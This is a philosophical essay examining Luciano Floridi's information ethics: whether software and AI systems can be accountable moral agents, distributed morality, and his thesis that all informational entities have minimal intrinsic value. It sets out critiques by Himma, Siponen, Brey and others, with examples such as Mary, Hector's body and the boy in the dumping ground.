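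If a hospital thermostat monitored patients' well-being as well as the air temperature, its threshold function could be the difference between the patients' actual well-being and the level the hospital wants for them. For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders counted any wrongly sorted message as an evil, but a program that is still learning can hardly avoid a few, so the later standard is more realistic. Organisations have thresholds too, such as fair treatment of employees and honesty towards other companies, but nobody has yet put these into numbers.

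The arithmetic is simple because people make the ethical judgement earlier, when they choose what to measure and how much failure to accept. A percentage of wrongly sorted messages counts a lost advertisement the same as a lost letter from a hospital. The method also fails to separate moral faults from other kinds, so it can label unethical what most people would call a poor product. Floridi and Sanders suppose, "with a little contrivance", that a company sells a computer game with something like Menace inside. They call the program unethical if it still loses after a sufficient learning period, because customers would find the game too easy and it might fail in the market.

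### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, two notions that usually go together. An agent is accountable for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action. It is also responsible only if it has intentions, consciousness and the other mental attitudes that make praise and blame appropriate. This distinction is their reply to the many philosophers who conclude that an email filter cannot be a moral agent because nobody would put it on trial.

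In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi uses search-and-rescue dogs to illustrate the difference between being the source of good or evil and being morally responsible for it. The dogs often save lives by finding missing people. A dog treats the search as a game, so it has no moral responsibility for the rescue, but Floridi counts it as a moral agent because it is the source of something good. Oedipus shows that the distinction also applies to people. He tried not to kill his father and did not know that he had married his mother, so he was not responsible for either evil, although he was the source of both. Parents also tell small children that they have done something wrong long before they hold them fully responsible.

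When Floridi calls a program accountable for a harm, he means that the harm came from the program and that the program meets the three conditions. This requires much less than accountability in everyday English, which means having to explain oneself to somebody, something a dog cannot do. Confusing the two senses makes his conclusions seem more alarming than they are.

Accountable agents can still face consequences. Floridi and Sanders propose three degrees of censure for harmful software: monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the infosphere, and deleting it without a backup. They point out that antivirus programs already do much the same when they repair, quarantine or delete a file. They add that these measures do not punish the software, just as building higher banks does not punish a river that floods.

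The river is an awkward comparison for this view, because engineers can hold back a flood without treating the river as a moral agent. If the label's only purpose were to prevent harm, it would be unnecessary. The condition of adaptability offers a better defence of it. A trainer can teach a dog to search more carefully, and an email filter can improve when its user corrects it, but a river can't learn. It makes some sense to apply standards of conduct to things that can change their conduct when corrected, even if they don't understand the standards.

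### When no single act is wrong

The same distinction lets Floridi consider moral results that no single agent produces. He uses "distributed morality" to mean good or evil that emerges from the interactions of many agents, whose individual actions may be morally neutral or nearly so. He compares the process to an "invisible hand", Adam Smith's image for how private dealings add up to a public result.

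In the case of the delayed ambulance, each driver had an ordinary reason to be on the road and removing one car would have made no difference, yet together the cars caused someone's death. The four-way classification handles this badly because it puts traffic, along with pollution, among the heteronomous artificial agents, whose evils Floridi and Sanders trace directly to human beings, even though no driver did anything wrong. Distributed morality describes the case better and suggests a different remedy, such as a lane for emergency vehicles. Good results can arise in the same way, as when ten thousand donations of one pound, none of which would achieve much alone, pay for a clinic.

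Organisations can also count as agents. A company interacts with its staff and with other firms, makes decisions internally and changes its strategy, so it meets the three conditions at a suitable level of abstraction. Floridi objects to the usual view of corporate agency because it accepts companies as moral agents only by assuming that they reduce to identifiable human beings, "like ghosts in the legal machine".

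Software gives him another reason to drop that assumption. Teams write it under managers' instructions, often using ready-made components of uncertain origin. Other people test and maintain it, and programs may then interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Floridi and Sanders conclude that sometimes no responsible individual can be found. But people can still have been in a position to prevent an emergent result. The drivers who delayed the ambulance did nothing wrong, but the city's planners may have ignored years of complaints about that road.

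### Does acting require a mind?

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that something can act without mental states. Floridi and Sanders anticipated several versions of this objection, including that machines have no goals. They reply that goals could easily be added to the conditions for agency and that much software would still meet them. They included goals in their 2001 definition of autonomy but left them out of the 2004 account so that it could cover groups and institutions, whose effects may match nobody's aim. The omission still troubles people who classify AI systems. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which adopts the three conditions in part, notes that designers typically build artificial systems to fulfil specific objectives.

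For free will, Floridi and Sanders require only that an agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. They think a system meets this requirement if its next state is not fully determined at the level of abstraction being used. This stretches the meaning of "chosen" when the system's move is a random draw from a matchbox.

The hardest question is whether an agent must have intentions. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026), Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri draw on the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who argued in 2009 that an event is an action only if its cause lies in the agent's inner states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, a woman acts when she drinks a glass of milk because she believes it will quench her thirst, but not when she faints and knocks the glass over. Himma also held that moral agency requires consciousness,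 which would exclude any machine without it, however well it behaved. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri apply the point to software that selects job applicants or diagnoses illness. Its decisions may have serious moral effects, but it does not understand fairness or harm, so they regard calling it an agent as a metaphor.

Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can observe intentions directly, even in human beings. They would identify agents by their observable behaviour and consider mental states only later, when deciding who is responsible. They add that a consequentialist could recognise people as sources of welfare and harm even if they were zombies with no inner life.

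The first part of this reply is weak, because courts routinely infer intention from letters, purchases and lies, without direct access to a defendant's mind. The second part is stronger, because much moral assessment does concern effects. Himma and Floridi are then using "moral agent" differently, Himma for something that acts for reasons and Floridi for a source of good or harm whose rules can change. Both concepts may be useful. The dispute would be merely verbal if the choice of words had no practical consequences, but Floridi's critics in computer ethics think it has some.

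### The people behind the system

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, she denied them agency because all behaviour has causes, but only actions can also be explained by the agent's reasons. She still did not consider computers morally neutral. Designers build their intentions into a system and users add their own, so the system becomes part of what people do. Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller later warned that describing computers as independent moral agents is a choice, and that it hides the people who design and deploy them.

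Floridi can answer that a program's accountability does not cancel its designer's responsibility, since these are different relations and both can hold at once. He also says that the theory makes it more urgent to understand creators' responsibility better. But he and Sanders list being able to "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual" among the advantages of their view. Stopping there would also benefit a company in court over its software. The theory does not require an investigator to stop early, but its three conditions provide no way to decide how far to continue.

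Brey (2014) keeps part of the insight without calling artefacts agents. In his structural ethics, they are "moral factors", parts of a network that have moral implications. The term would suit the surgery monitor well but a learning system less well, because it puts something that can change its behaviour when corrected in the same class as a speed bump.

A third objection to Floridi uses his own method of levels of abstraction. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They distinguish the user's level of abstraction from the designer's. A user sees a system that seems to decide for itself, while the designer sees the table of rules that controls it and knows which entries the program can alter. They conclude that the designer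 keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the program can alter the whole table.

Floridi and Sanders had already conceded much of this with Menace, whose agency disappears when someone opens the boxes. They defend the higher level by arguing that users of commercial software normally have no access to its code. Strangely, this implies that a firm could abolish a program's agency by publishing the code. The implication is less strange if the choice of level depends on its purpose, as Floridi says it should. Someone deciding whether to rely on an email filter needs the user's level, and someone assigning blame after an accident needs the designer's as well.

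The designers of a large neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, can inspect every number and still be unable to predict what the network will do. By the standard that Floridi and Sanders apply to Menace, the network stops being adaptable once those numbers count as part of its state, even if nobody can interpret them. But blame usually depends on what people could have foreseen rather than what they could have inspected, and a designer who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has at least foreseen that it may do something unexpected.

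### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied the 2004 account to ChatGPT and other large language models, which generate text from statistical patterns they learn from enormous quantities of writing. He argued that these models "do not think, reason or understand" but are a new form of agency, and that AI has "liberated agency from intelligence". A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better. In the past, the only agents people knew with that ability were living creatures and the gods and spirits they believed in.

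As early as 2001, Floridi and Sanders warned that people might never build truly intelligent artificial agents but could certainly give them plenty of autonomy, and that this imbalance was dangerous. Floridi has since explained how unintelligent agents can succeed. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his 2023 book on AI describes "enveloping", which means adapting an environment to a machine. For example, a dishwasher can clean plates without copying how a person washes them because its makers enclosed the task in a box suited to the machine. According to Floridi, people are adapting much of the world to AI in a similar way.

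Some of the evidence in the 2023 paper is out of date. ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, a riddle that current systems solve easily. This does not refute Floridi's thesis, which concerns how the systems succeed. But the thesis is hard to reconcile with his earlier method. In 2004 he and Sanders set inner states aside because observers have no reliable access to them. Someone applying that method consistently would say that the chosen level of abstraction does not show whether language models understand, but Floridi states flatly that they do not.

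Floridi developed the position in *La differenza fondamentale*, published in Italy in 2025 and in Spanish in 2026 as *Esto no es inteligencia*. According to Montanucci's (2026) review of the book, AI systems count as agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but their agency differs fundamentally from human agency because they lack intentionality, consciousness and the capacity to set their own purposes. Floridi keeps the 2004 theory he proposed with Sanders but shifts the emphasis from what H and W have in common to what separates them.

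Recent critics doubt that such systems act at all. Wong (2025) objects that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, assume that these systems can act. The objection fits the 2023 paper, but the 2004 paper argues for the claim at length. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* calls something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. It adds that when a person supervises a language model, the two act together, and that this partnership involves intelligence because it includes a human. This argument weakens as supervision becomes lighter, since a person who merely switches a system on contributes little intelligence to what it does next.

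*From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions but are not agents. Floridi could accept a tentacle as an agent at a suitable level of abstraction, just as he accepts both a company and its employees. But then we could not use the three conditions to determine where one agent ends and another begins, which we need to know before we can identify the source of a harm.

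Other philosophers no longer look for a single boundary. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes a system by an "agency profile" with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. An email filter and a system that plans and carries out a week's work may both pass Floridi's test, but the filter would score low on most dimensions and the other system much higher on several. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) cites Floridi's three conditions alongside Dung's profile for medicine, where proposed systems differ widely in how far they would work without supervision. The profile is more useful to a hospital deciding how closely to supervise such a system, because every system the hospital is considering may already count as an agent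 in Floridi's sense.

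## Why every informational entity can be a receiver

Being a receiver requires far less than being an agent. A rock fails the tests of agency, but Floridi thinks that anyone who smashes it acts on something with a moral claim, however weak. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he makes being an informational entity "the minimal condition of possibility of moral worth", which means that all informational entities, and only they, have some value in themselves.

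Anything that could exist is an informational entity, so only logical contradictions, such as a round square, are excluded as receivers. In *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?*, Floridi counts a grain of sand, a diary, a mathematical theory and a way of greeting someone as informational entities.

### A small claim that others can outweigh

Floridi uses "intrinsic value" to mean value that does not depend on a thing's being useful or dear to somebody. In *The Ethics of Information*, he chooses this sense over a stronger one that philosophers also use, in which the value exists whether or not there is anyone to judge it. He also distinguishes intrinsic value from symbolic value. People may respect a piece of cloth as a flag or a woman as a police officer, but the officer loses that kind of respect when she retires, although she is still the same person. A thing has intrinsic value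 because of what it is, and keeps that value for as long as it exists.

This value calls for respect, which Floridi defines as "a disinterested, appreciative and careful attention", together with a readiness to treat the thing accordingly when possible. He sums up the minimum that everything deserves in the "ontological equality principle". As worded in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, the principle gives every entity, simply because of what it is, a "minimal, initial, overridable, equal right to exist and develop" in a way that suits its nature. The 1999 version lacked the word "minimal".

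Entities are equal only in their starting claim, much as workers can share a minimum wage and still earn very different amounts. Some readers have taken the word "equal" to mean that a stone matters as much as a child, but Floridi had already written in 1999 that entities "do not share the same degree of dignity". He gives the highest degree to those that can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it, namely human beings and, if they exist, fully intelligent robots, angels and gods. Other claims can also outweigh the starting claim. Floridi points out that environmental ethics permits culling and does not oblige anyone to feed wild carnivores a vegetarian diet, and he considers his own theory equally reasonable.

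The theory does not make news items and computer files sacred, though other readers have thought it does. An entity's minimal value does not come from its content, so a true report has no more of it than a false one. Not every deletion matters much, either. Floridi calls the idea that destroying an old copy of a database is a moral crime "just too silly".

The thesis is therefore more modest than it sounds, but still substantial. Most people would say that a grain of sand has no moral claim at all, not even a tiny one. Floridi offers two main arguments against this view. In one, he starts with a human being and removes her attributes one by one, and in the other, he challenges anyone who excludes some things to justify the boundary.

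### Mary and the Kantian answers

Kant held that everything has either a price or a dignity. Things with a price are valuable because someone needs or likes them, and something else can replace them. Only free and rational beings have dignity, which is absolute and has no degrees. For Kant, therefore, the beings that can show respect are exactly the beings that deserve it. Floridi objects that this leaves out a third possibility, a value that does not depend on anyone's interests but is still less than absolute. To show the need for it, he imagines a woman called Mary:

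1. Mary is born irreversibly brain-dead, so she is not free or rational and never will be.
2. She still deserves some respect for her own sake. For instance, other people may not dispose of her organs as they like.
3. On Kant's view, only free and rational beings deserve respect for their own sake.
4. A Kantian must therefore either deny step 2 or find some sense in which Mary is free and rational after all.
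5. No such sense is strong enough.
6. Mary's claim to respect must therefore rest on something that she actually has.

Floridi grants that a Kantian could consistently accept that Mary deserves no respect. But taking her organs would then raise no moral question, which he thinks clashes with some of our most elementary moral intuitions.

The alternative is to argue that Mary is still free "in principle". If this means only that her being free involves no contradiction, the argument is too broad, because it would also make a chicken free in principle.

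It might instead mean that Mary has the potential to be free, because she is human and only a misfortune prevents her from realising it. Floridi considers this the best of the Kantian replies but rejects it for two reasons. First, it would fit someone who is temporarily drugged, but Mary's loss is permanent. Second, a potential can disappear, as when a healthy man who could have become a marathon runner loses his legs.

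All that remains of this reply is the claim that Mary, unlike the chicken, would have been free in ordinary circumstances. Floridi accepts this claim but thinks it justifies only "counterfactual respect". It shows that Mary would have deserved respect if things had been different, not that she deserves it now.

In the first version of the argument, the woman was called Lisa, the animal was a dog, and Lisa became brain-dead instead of being born so. Making the woman brain-dead from birth strengthened the argument. A Kantian can say that people should still honour the choices Lisa once made, as they honour a will, but this reply doesn't apply to Mary, who never made any.

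The argument depends most on step 2, particularly the words "for her own sake". Someone might protect Mary's body out of consideration for her parents, or because a hospital that treated her as a store of spare parts might become careless with other patients. Neither reason requires Mary to have any value of her own. Floridi presents her value as a reasonable assumption that most people share, and it probably is, but the argument does not prove it. Readers may also doubt whether Kant held exactly the view in step 3, and in a footnote to the 2013 book Floridi invites them to replace the name with "Kent" if they do not recognise his Kant.

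### From Mary to Hector's body

Floridi uses the programming idea of inheritance to identify what Mary still has. An attribute of a class is local if it first appears in that class, and inherited if it comes from a more general one. Freedom is a local attribute of persons, while the capacity for pleasure and pain is inherited, because persons have it as animals. Kant looked for the source of moral value only among the local attributes. Floridi agrees that these give persons their special dignity, but he thinks that inherited attributes also have value and can remain when the local ones are gone.

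Floridi concludes that Mary deserves respect at least "as a living organism capable of feelings". But Mary is brain-dead in his example, so she lacks the capacity for feelings, including pain, as well as freedom. The only attribute left to support this step is that her body is alive.

Floridi holds that even a person's corpse keeps some value as an informational entity, citing the last book of the *Iliad*. After killing Hector, Achilles drags the body behind his chariot for days around the tomb of his friend Patroclus. Apollo protests to the other gods that Achilles "outrages the senseless clay".

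In his 1999 paper, Floridi argues that other theories can condemn Achilles' treatment of Hector's corpse only by considering someone other than Hector. Consequentialists point to the grief of Hector's family, and virtue ethicists to Achilles' own character, while a Kantian appeal fails because Achilles would accept the same treatment for himself. Floridi concludes that only information ethics considers the dead man. But Apollo's speech against Achilles fits virtue ethics at least as well. Apollo begins by complaining that Achilles has lost all pity and shame, asks what honour he will gain, and calls the corpse clay only at the end.

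The argument also has difficulty moving from corpses to things in general. People respect Hector's body because it was Hector's, and would not feel the same about an equal weight of earth. Floridi can reply that a body's history is part of the data that make it the entity it is. But then people respect the body for something particular to it, not for the minimal nature it shares with the earth. The argument needs the premise that a corpse deserves respect for what it is now, regardless of whose body it was, and the story of Hector does not separate that premise from respect for Hector himself.

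In another example from the 1999 paper, Floridi imagines cloned cows that are alive but have no sensations, so people carve off meat whenever they need it. He expects most readers to find this repugnant even though the cows don't suffer, and he explains the reaction by appealing to the integrity of the animal's body. He sees nothing wrong with growing spare lungs or extra blood for oneself, since these serve their purpose when someone uses them. But he thinks it would be wrong to clone a whole twin without sensation to harvest its organs, because removing an arm would turn the twin into something "it was not meant to be". This argument relies on a living body having a purpose. A stone has no purpose, so a reader can share Floridi's reaction to the cows and the twin and still deny that stones have any value.

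### Why not stop at living things?

Floridi's second main argument starts from the admission that persons are not the only things that deserve respect. We then have to decide where to stop extending that respect. We could include everything that can feel, or everything that is alive, but Floridi argues that each such boundary depends on an arbitrary choice of level of abstraction. If life can matter apart from human interests, he asks, why not existence? He sees no good reason to stop "anywhere else but at the bottom", and he claims that the argument shifts at least part of the burden of proof to his critics.

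Floridi also offers evidence that people already respect lifeless things. Under one code, geologists should not deface rocks with painted numbers or clusters of drill holes. The Italian Library Association's code lists duties towards documents as well as readers, and UNESCO protects songs and customs as intangible heritage. These practices can also be explained by people's interests, since later visitors will want to see the rock, later readers will need the documents and communities care about their songs. Floridi sees no apparent reason for the geologists' rule other than respect for the environment, but he has not ruled out concern for later visitors.

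He also quotes Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded deep ecology, on the equal right of all things in the biosphere "to live and blossom". Floridi's 2013 book quotes a longer passage, in which Naess writes about "ways and forms of life". Naess therefore supports extending respect to all living things, and it is Floridi who replaces the biosphere with the infosphere.

The crucial premise is that no morally relevant difference separates living things from everything else. One obvious candidate is that things can go well or badly for a living creature, but seemingly not for a pebble. If this is a good reason to draw the boundary at life, the boundary is not arbitrary. The American philosopher Paul Taylor based a theory on this reason, so Floridi had to answer him.

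### Paul Taylor and the good of a thing

*The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) sets out an environmental ethics with three parts: an attitude of respect for nature, beliefs about the natural world that support this attitude, and rules for acting on it. Taylor regarded each organism as a "teleological centre of life", whose activities tend towards its own survival and growth. An organism therefore has a good of its own even if it has no awareness. A drought is bad for an oak, although the oak feels nothing. According to the teaching summary *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, all organisms, including human beings, have equal worth in Taylor's theory, but species and ecosystems as such have none.

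Floridi restates Taylor's argument in six steps and then revises it. The table combines the last two steps.

| Step | Taylor's argument, as Floridi states it | Floridi's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thing deserves moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value | The same |
| 2a | It has intrinsic value if and only if it has a good of its own, so that events can benefit or harm it | It has a good of its own, so that events can enhance or damage it |
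| 2b | and its flourishing is a good thing | and its existence as what it is is a good thing |
| 3 | All living things meet both conditions | All existing things meet both conditions |
| 4 | So all living things deserve respect | So all existing things deserve some respect |
| 5 | Non-living things do not meet the conditions, so they deserve none | Omitted |

Floridi objects that Taylor's second step is both too broad and too narrow. It includes a company, a political party or a program that pursues goals, since events can benefit or harm them, although none of them is alive. It excludes the two giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001. It would also exclude God, if God exists, since nothing can harm God or help God flourish. Floridi concludes that benefit and harm are only the forms that enhancement and damage take in living things. An explosion damages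 a statue even though the statue has no goals.

Floridi welcomes two consequences of the revision. A whole valley can have value as a system, not just through the organisms in it. Value also has to come in degrees, because the argument now covers everything and it is no longer plausible that everything deserves the same respect.

Floridi's revised argument repeats a flaw he criticises in Taylor's. He objects to Taylor's "if and only if" because having a good of its own should be sufficient, but not necessary, for a thing to have value. Yet he keeps "if and only if" in his own second step. This affects one of his test cases, a God whom nothing can harm, since presumably nothing can damage or enhance such a God either. Read strictly, the revised argument therefore excludes God, just as Taylor's does. With a plain "if", it excludes nothing, but it also gives no reason to include God.

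The flaw is easy to repair. Step 2b is a more serious problem, as is the claim in step 3 that everything meets it. Taylor asks readers to agree that it is good when living things flourish, which many people already believe. Floridi asks them to agree that the existence of each thing, as the thing it is, is good. Accepting this means accepting nearly all of the conclusion, so anybody who thinks that pebbles do not matter will reject it. Replacing harm with damage shows that a non-living thing can change for the worse by some standard, but not that the change matters morally.

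### The unique database

Floridi tests that premise most directly by adapting a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet almost exactly like ours called twin earth. In Floridi's version, the only difference is that a unique database has been lost in our world but is intact on twin earth. He concludes that twin earth is better, perhaps only very slightly, "because it would be an ontologically richer place", meaning that more exists there.

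The database is unique, so this case differs from that of the old copy whose deletion he dismissed. The condition that nothing else differs between the two worlds is harder to keep in mind. If the database contains two centuries of rainfall records, most of us will prefer the world that still has them, but we may be thinking of the scientists who could use them one day. To test intrinsic value, we have to imagine that nobody will ever open the database or miss it.

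Suppose the database held random digits that no one will ever read, instead of rainfall records. Floridi's thesis implies that twin earth would still be the better world, because an entity's minimal value does not depend on its meaning. If you no longer prefer twin earth after this change, you were valuing the records as knowledge. The argument relies on the premise that a world with more in it is better for that reason alone. The example illustrates this premise but gives no independent reason to believe it.

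The test also seems to require a stronger sense of "intrinsic" than the one Floridi said he needed, which was value that does not depend on use or affection. If the people of the two worlds are exactly alike in what they think and care about, the difference in value can't come from them. Things would have to be valuable whether or not anyone judges them so.

### Recognising value in something unlike oneself

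If the database has value, an agent still has to recognise it. Kant had no difficulty here, because in his view those who deserve respect are the same kind of being as those who show it. The agent can therefore ask how it would want to be treated in the receiver's place, as the Golden Rule suggests. Floridi calls this "reflective respect" and admits that it works less well as the receiver becomes less like the agent. It gives some guidance about a dog, less about a tree and hardly any about a database. The agent may also end up pretending that the database has feelings.

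His answer consists of two principles:

- **Ontic uniformity** is the agent's recognition that he or she is also an informational entity and shares that minimal nature with everything else in the infosphere.
- **Ontic solidarity** is the agent's practice of treating everything in the infosphere, by default, as having at least a minimal value that other considerations can outweigh.

In effect, Floridi applies the Golden Rule at the highest level of abstraction. You consider what respect you would expect from others simply as an informational entity, then extend the same respect to every other such entity. He concedes that this attitude is more abstract and less spontaneous than sympathy, and that it requires a change in moral sensibility.

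If I consider myself only as an informational entity, it is hard to know what to expect from others. I want people not to damage me because damage hurts, frightens me or ruins my plans, and none of these reasons applies when I am described only by what I share with a database. Ontic uniformity requires only that I accept this description of myself, which I can easily do. Moving to solidarity requires the further premise that what the description identifies is also a source of value. Someone who already accepts that premise from the earlier arguments can use the two principles to apply it, but the principles do not add support for it.

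Even then, the agent knows only that the thing has some value, not how to treat it well. In 1999, Floridi left the nature of each class of entity to separate inquiries, such as the study of human rights for human beings. He concluded that "our first duty is epistemic", meaning that, whenever possible, we should try to understand a thing before we act on it.

### A boy in a dumping ground

Floridi holds that even a claim this small can affect a decision, because there isn't always a weightier consideration that settles the matter first. In his vandalism example, from the 1999 paper, he removes such considerations one by one.

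Floridi imagines a boy playing alone in a dumping ground full of abandoned cars. Nobody else ever comes there, and nobody will ever use anything in it. The boy throws stones at the windscreens and lights, and enjoys himself enormously. Floridi expects most people to feel that the boy is doing something mildly wrong, and argues that the usual ethical theories cannot explain why.

An ethics centred on life gives no grounds for objecting, since the boy harms no living thing and broken glass does not change the condition of a dump. A consequentialist should, if anything, approve, because the game adds to the happiness in the world. The boy could be doing something better, but that does not make the game wrong. Kant's rule against using people merely as means does not apply, because the boy is playing alone. Like the Kantian hacker, he would also be glad for anyone else to join in.

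Floridi thinks that virtue ethics comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the boy's game. On that view, the game is wrong because it may make him a more destructive person. Floridi replies that we predict this only because we already disapprove of the game, and that the prediction may be false. A boy who never broke a windscreen might grow up repressed, and David must have practised somewhere before he killed Goliath. In information ethics, the game itself is wrong because the boy fails to respect the cars for what they are and pointlessly increases entropy, in Floridi's sense.

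Floridi's reply to virtue ethics is too quick, because a virtue ethicist can say that enjoying destruction for its own sake is a bad way to behave now, without predicting what the boy will become. Floridi's own explanation is similar, since he writes that we find the boy's "lack of care" blameworthy.

The case of the boy breaking windscreens supports Floridi's thesis only if at least part of the wrong lies in what happens to the cars. We can test this by imagining that a hailstorm broke the same windscreens. Nobody is to blame for a hailstorm, but Floridi holds that a process can be bad without anyone intending it, so the loss should still matter. Readers who regret the broken glass even then share his intuition about the value of things, while those who don't were objecting to the boy's behaviour.

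## Rival views of what deserves moral respect

Floridi used the boy in the dumping ground to argue that the older ethical theories cannot explain a wrong that most people recognise. Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, thinks they can. A Kantian may say we have an indirect duty to avoid wanton destruction because it makes people vicious, the reason Kant gave against cruelty to animals for sport. A utilitarian may condemn the game if people in general disapprove of it. If the game harms nobody, Siponen doubts that it is wrong, and he compares the boy to a martial artist who breaks bricks for fun.

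The utilitarian answer is weak because nobody else is ever at the dump to disapprove. The Kantian answer depends on a kind of prediction about the boy's character that Floridi had already rejected. The example of the martial artist breaking bricks is harder to dismiss. Floridi could say that the martial artist has a purpose, such as keeping in practice, that outweighs the bricks' small claim to respect. But the boy has a purpose too, enjoyment, and it may be the martial artist's only purpose as well. People who judge the two differently are probably reacting to the boy's attitude, since the bricks and the windscreens end up equally broken.

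Siponen responds similarly to the Kantian hacker. A hacker who treats intrusion as a game may not understand what it does to other people, and education can remedy that. If he does understand, he can ask how he would feel if strangers read his email, and he may well fail Kant's test. Information ethics is no more able than Kant's ethics to help a hacker who doesn't understand. Siponen grants only that a utilitarian may find it hard to calculate the effects of actions taken on the internet.

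These replies remove much of the reason to replace the older theories, but they do not show that the new one is false. Siponen's attempt to show that is less convincing. He takes the equal right to exist and develop to imply that fishing, felling trees and killing cockroaches that spread disease are always wrong, and that a computer virus is entitled to spread. But Floridi wrote in 2008, in his replies to a collection of essays on his work, that destroying an entity can be a duty. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, a set of replies to other critics, he also rejects the general complaint that his theory is too demanding. He argues that nobody disputes what it takes to win an Olympic gold medal on the ground that few people can do it, and he sees no reason to expect a good life to be easier.

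That answers the complaint about difficulty, but it leaves the cockroach with a claim to moral respect so weak that it will hardly ever change a decision, so one can fairly ask what the claim amounts to.

### Duties to things and duties about them

A thing has moral standing only if somebody owes the thing itself a duty about how to treat it. If your neighbour's dog had no moral standing, you would still have a duty not to kick it, but you would owe that duty to your neighbour. Himma uses a case like this to explain the term in *There's something about Mary*. Almost everyone accepts that we have duties about how to treat statues, records and corpses, but Floridi's thesis is that we owe something to these things themselves.

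Himma also describes a weaker kind of standing, which requires people to have at least a respectable reason for destroying a thing. Floridi claims roughly this for the abandoned cars, and it clarifies what his "minimal" respect requires. Under this standard, someone could scrap a car for its steel but not smash it for no reason.

In his 2004 paper, Himma disputes Floridi's inference from the respect Mary deserves to respect for everything else. He thinks there are still other explanations for why she deserves respect besides her being an informational entity. Someone who once had moral standing may keep a claim to respect after death, and Mary may have acquired that standing before birth if her brain developed normally for a time. Religious believers can say that her soul survives and that mistreating her body harms it. One could even hold that material existence alone gives a thing standing.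 Himma does not find that view especially intuitive, but he finds it more plausible than Floridi's explanation.

None of these explanations is decisive. The appeal to Mary's earlier standing fails if her brain never formed properly, and the others are about as controversial as Floridi's. Himma's argument is stronger when he considers how much respect people show. They usually bury a stillborn child but rarely a miscarried fetus, and they show a stillborn child far more respect than a rock. All three are equally informational entities, so being one cannot explain the differences. Floridi would add that life, feeling and reason bring further value, but people who reject information ethics can say the same. The objection does not refute Floridi, since he needs to show only that informational entities deserve minimal respect. But it removes most of the support he hoped to get from Mary's case,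 because people feel they owe her body much more than that.

A reader could also give up the belief that Mary's body deserves respect instead of accepting Floridi's conclusion. Himma reports that his students who think death ends a person's existence tend to decide, on reflection, that we owe the dead nothing and that our customs about corpses and wills serve the living. Himma believes that Mary's body deserves respect, but he would sooner drop that belief than accept duties to rocks, boxes and nuclear weapons. He also considers Jane Roe, who died childless, so that her possible son John never existed. Nothing about John is contradictory, so on Floridi's definition he seems to be an informational entity with a claim to respect.

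One of Floridi's 2008 replies to his critics deals with the same appeal to common opinion that Himma makes, though Himma was not among those critics. Floridi wrote that what people normally value is a matter for sociology. Whole societies once denied the worth of slaves, women and foreigners, and it would be odd to say that they were right until somebody proved them wrong. Besides, many Buddhist, Hindu and Shinto cultures do find intrinsic value in things that have no feelings.

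This history is a good reason to distrust intuitions, but it does not provide an argument for extending moral concern from people to pebbles. Floridi had suggested that moral concern has steadily spread from the citizen to the biosphere and should now spread further. Himma answers that a trend does not justify its own continuation, and that most people have not accepted the step to animals, since they see nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed meat. He points out that the standard arguments for widening moral concern start from something the audience already believes. Nearly everybody thinks that cruelty to animals is wrong, and this belief leads easily to the view that animals have interests that count. Opponents of slavery could likewise point to the pain and intelligence of enslaved people, because slave owners already took their own pain and intelligence seriously. There is no obvious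 belief of this kind from which to argue for moral concern for pebbles. Floridi also cannot dismiss ordinary intuitions altogether, because his argument about Mary begins with one.

Himma tries to find a better starting point for Floridi. People want some knowledge for its own sake. Mathematicians, for instance, cared a great deal about Fermat's Last Theorem although nobody expected a practical benefit from it. This suggests that information has intrinsic value, but only in the sense that people pursue it as an end. It doesn't follow that they have duties to it, just as they pursue happiness as an end without having duties to happiness. The argument also applies only to knowledge, and Floridi needs one that covers things like rocks as well.

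Himma raises a further problem about what an informational entity is. He takes it to be a set of statements that describe a thing, so Mary is as different from the set describing her as a man is from a sentence about him. Such sets are abstract, like the number 2. Burning a disk that holds a database destroys the disk but not the set of statements about it. Floridi invited this reading when he wrote that the real pawn in chess is "not a material thing but a mental entity". In his 2008 replies, he rules it out by explaining information as something like a structural pattern in things rather than a description of them. Burning the disk can then destroy an informational entity, but the theory now depends on a view about what things are, not just about how to describe them.

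### Respect without intrinsic value

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that moral concern should extend beyond humans and include some lifeless things. But he objects to Floridi's last step, from the claim that some lifeless things deserve respect to the claim that everything has intrinsic value. People respect a flag for what it stands for, a lover's gift for what it means to the person who received it, and a hammer because its owner needs it, so respecting the hammer is a way of respecting its owner.

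Brey therefore proposes to keep respect for lifeless things but drop the claim that they have intrinsic value. On his account, such a thing deserves respect if it has symbolic value, or if it is or could be useful or dear to particular people or animals, or to humanity as a whole, and many things may meet none of these conditions.

The proposal works best for the Buddhas of Bamiyan, which meant a great deal to many people. Unlike a minimal value common to all things, it explains why blowing them up was worse than quarrying the same amount of rock from the same cliff.

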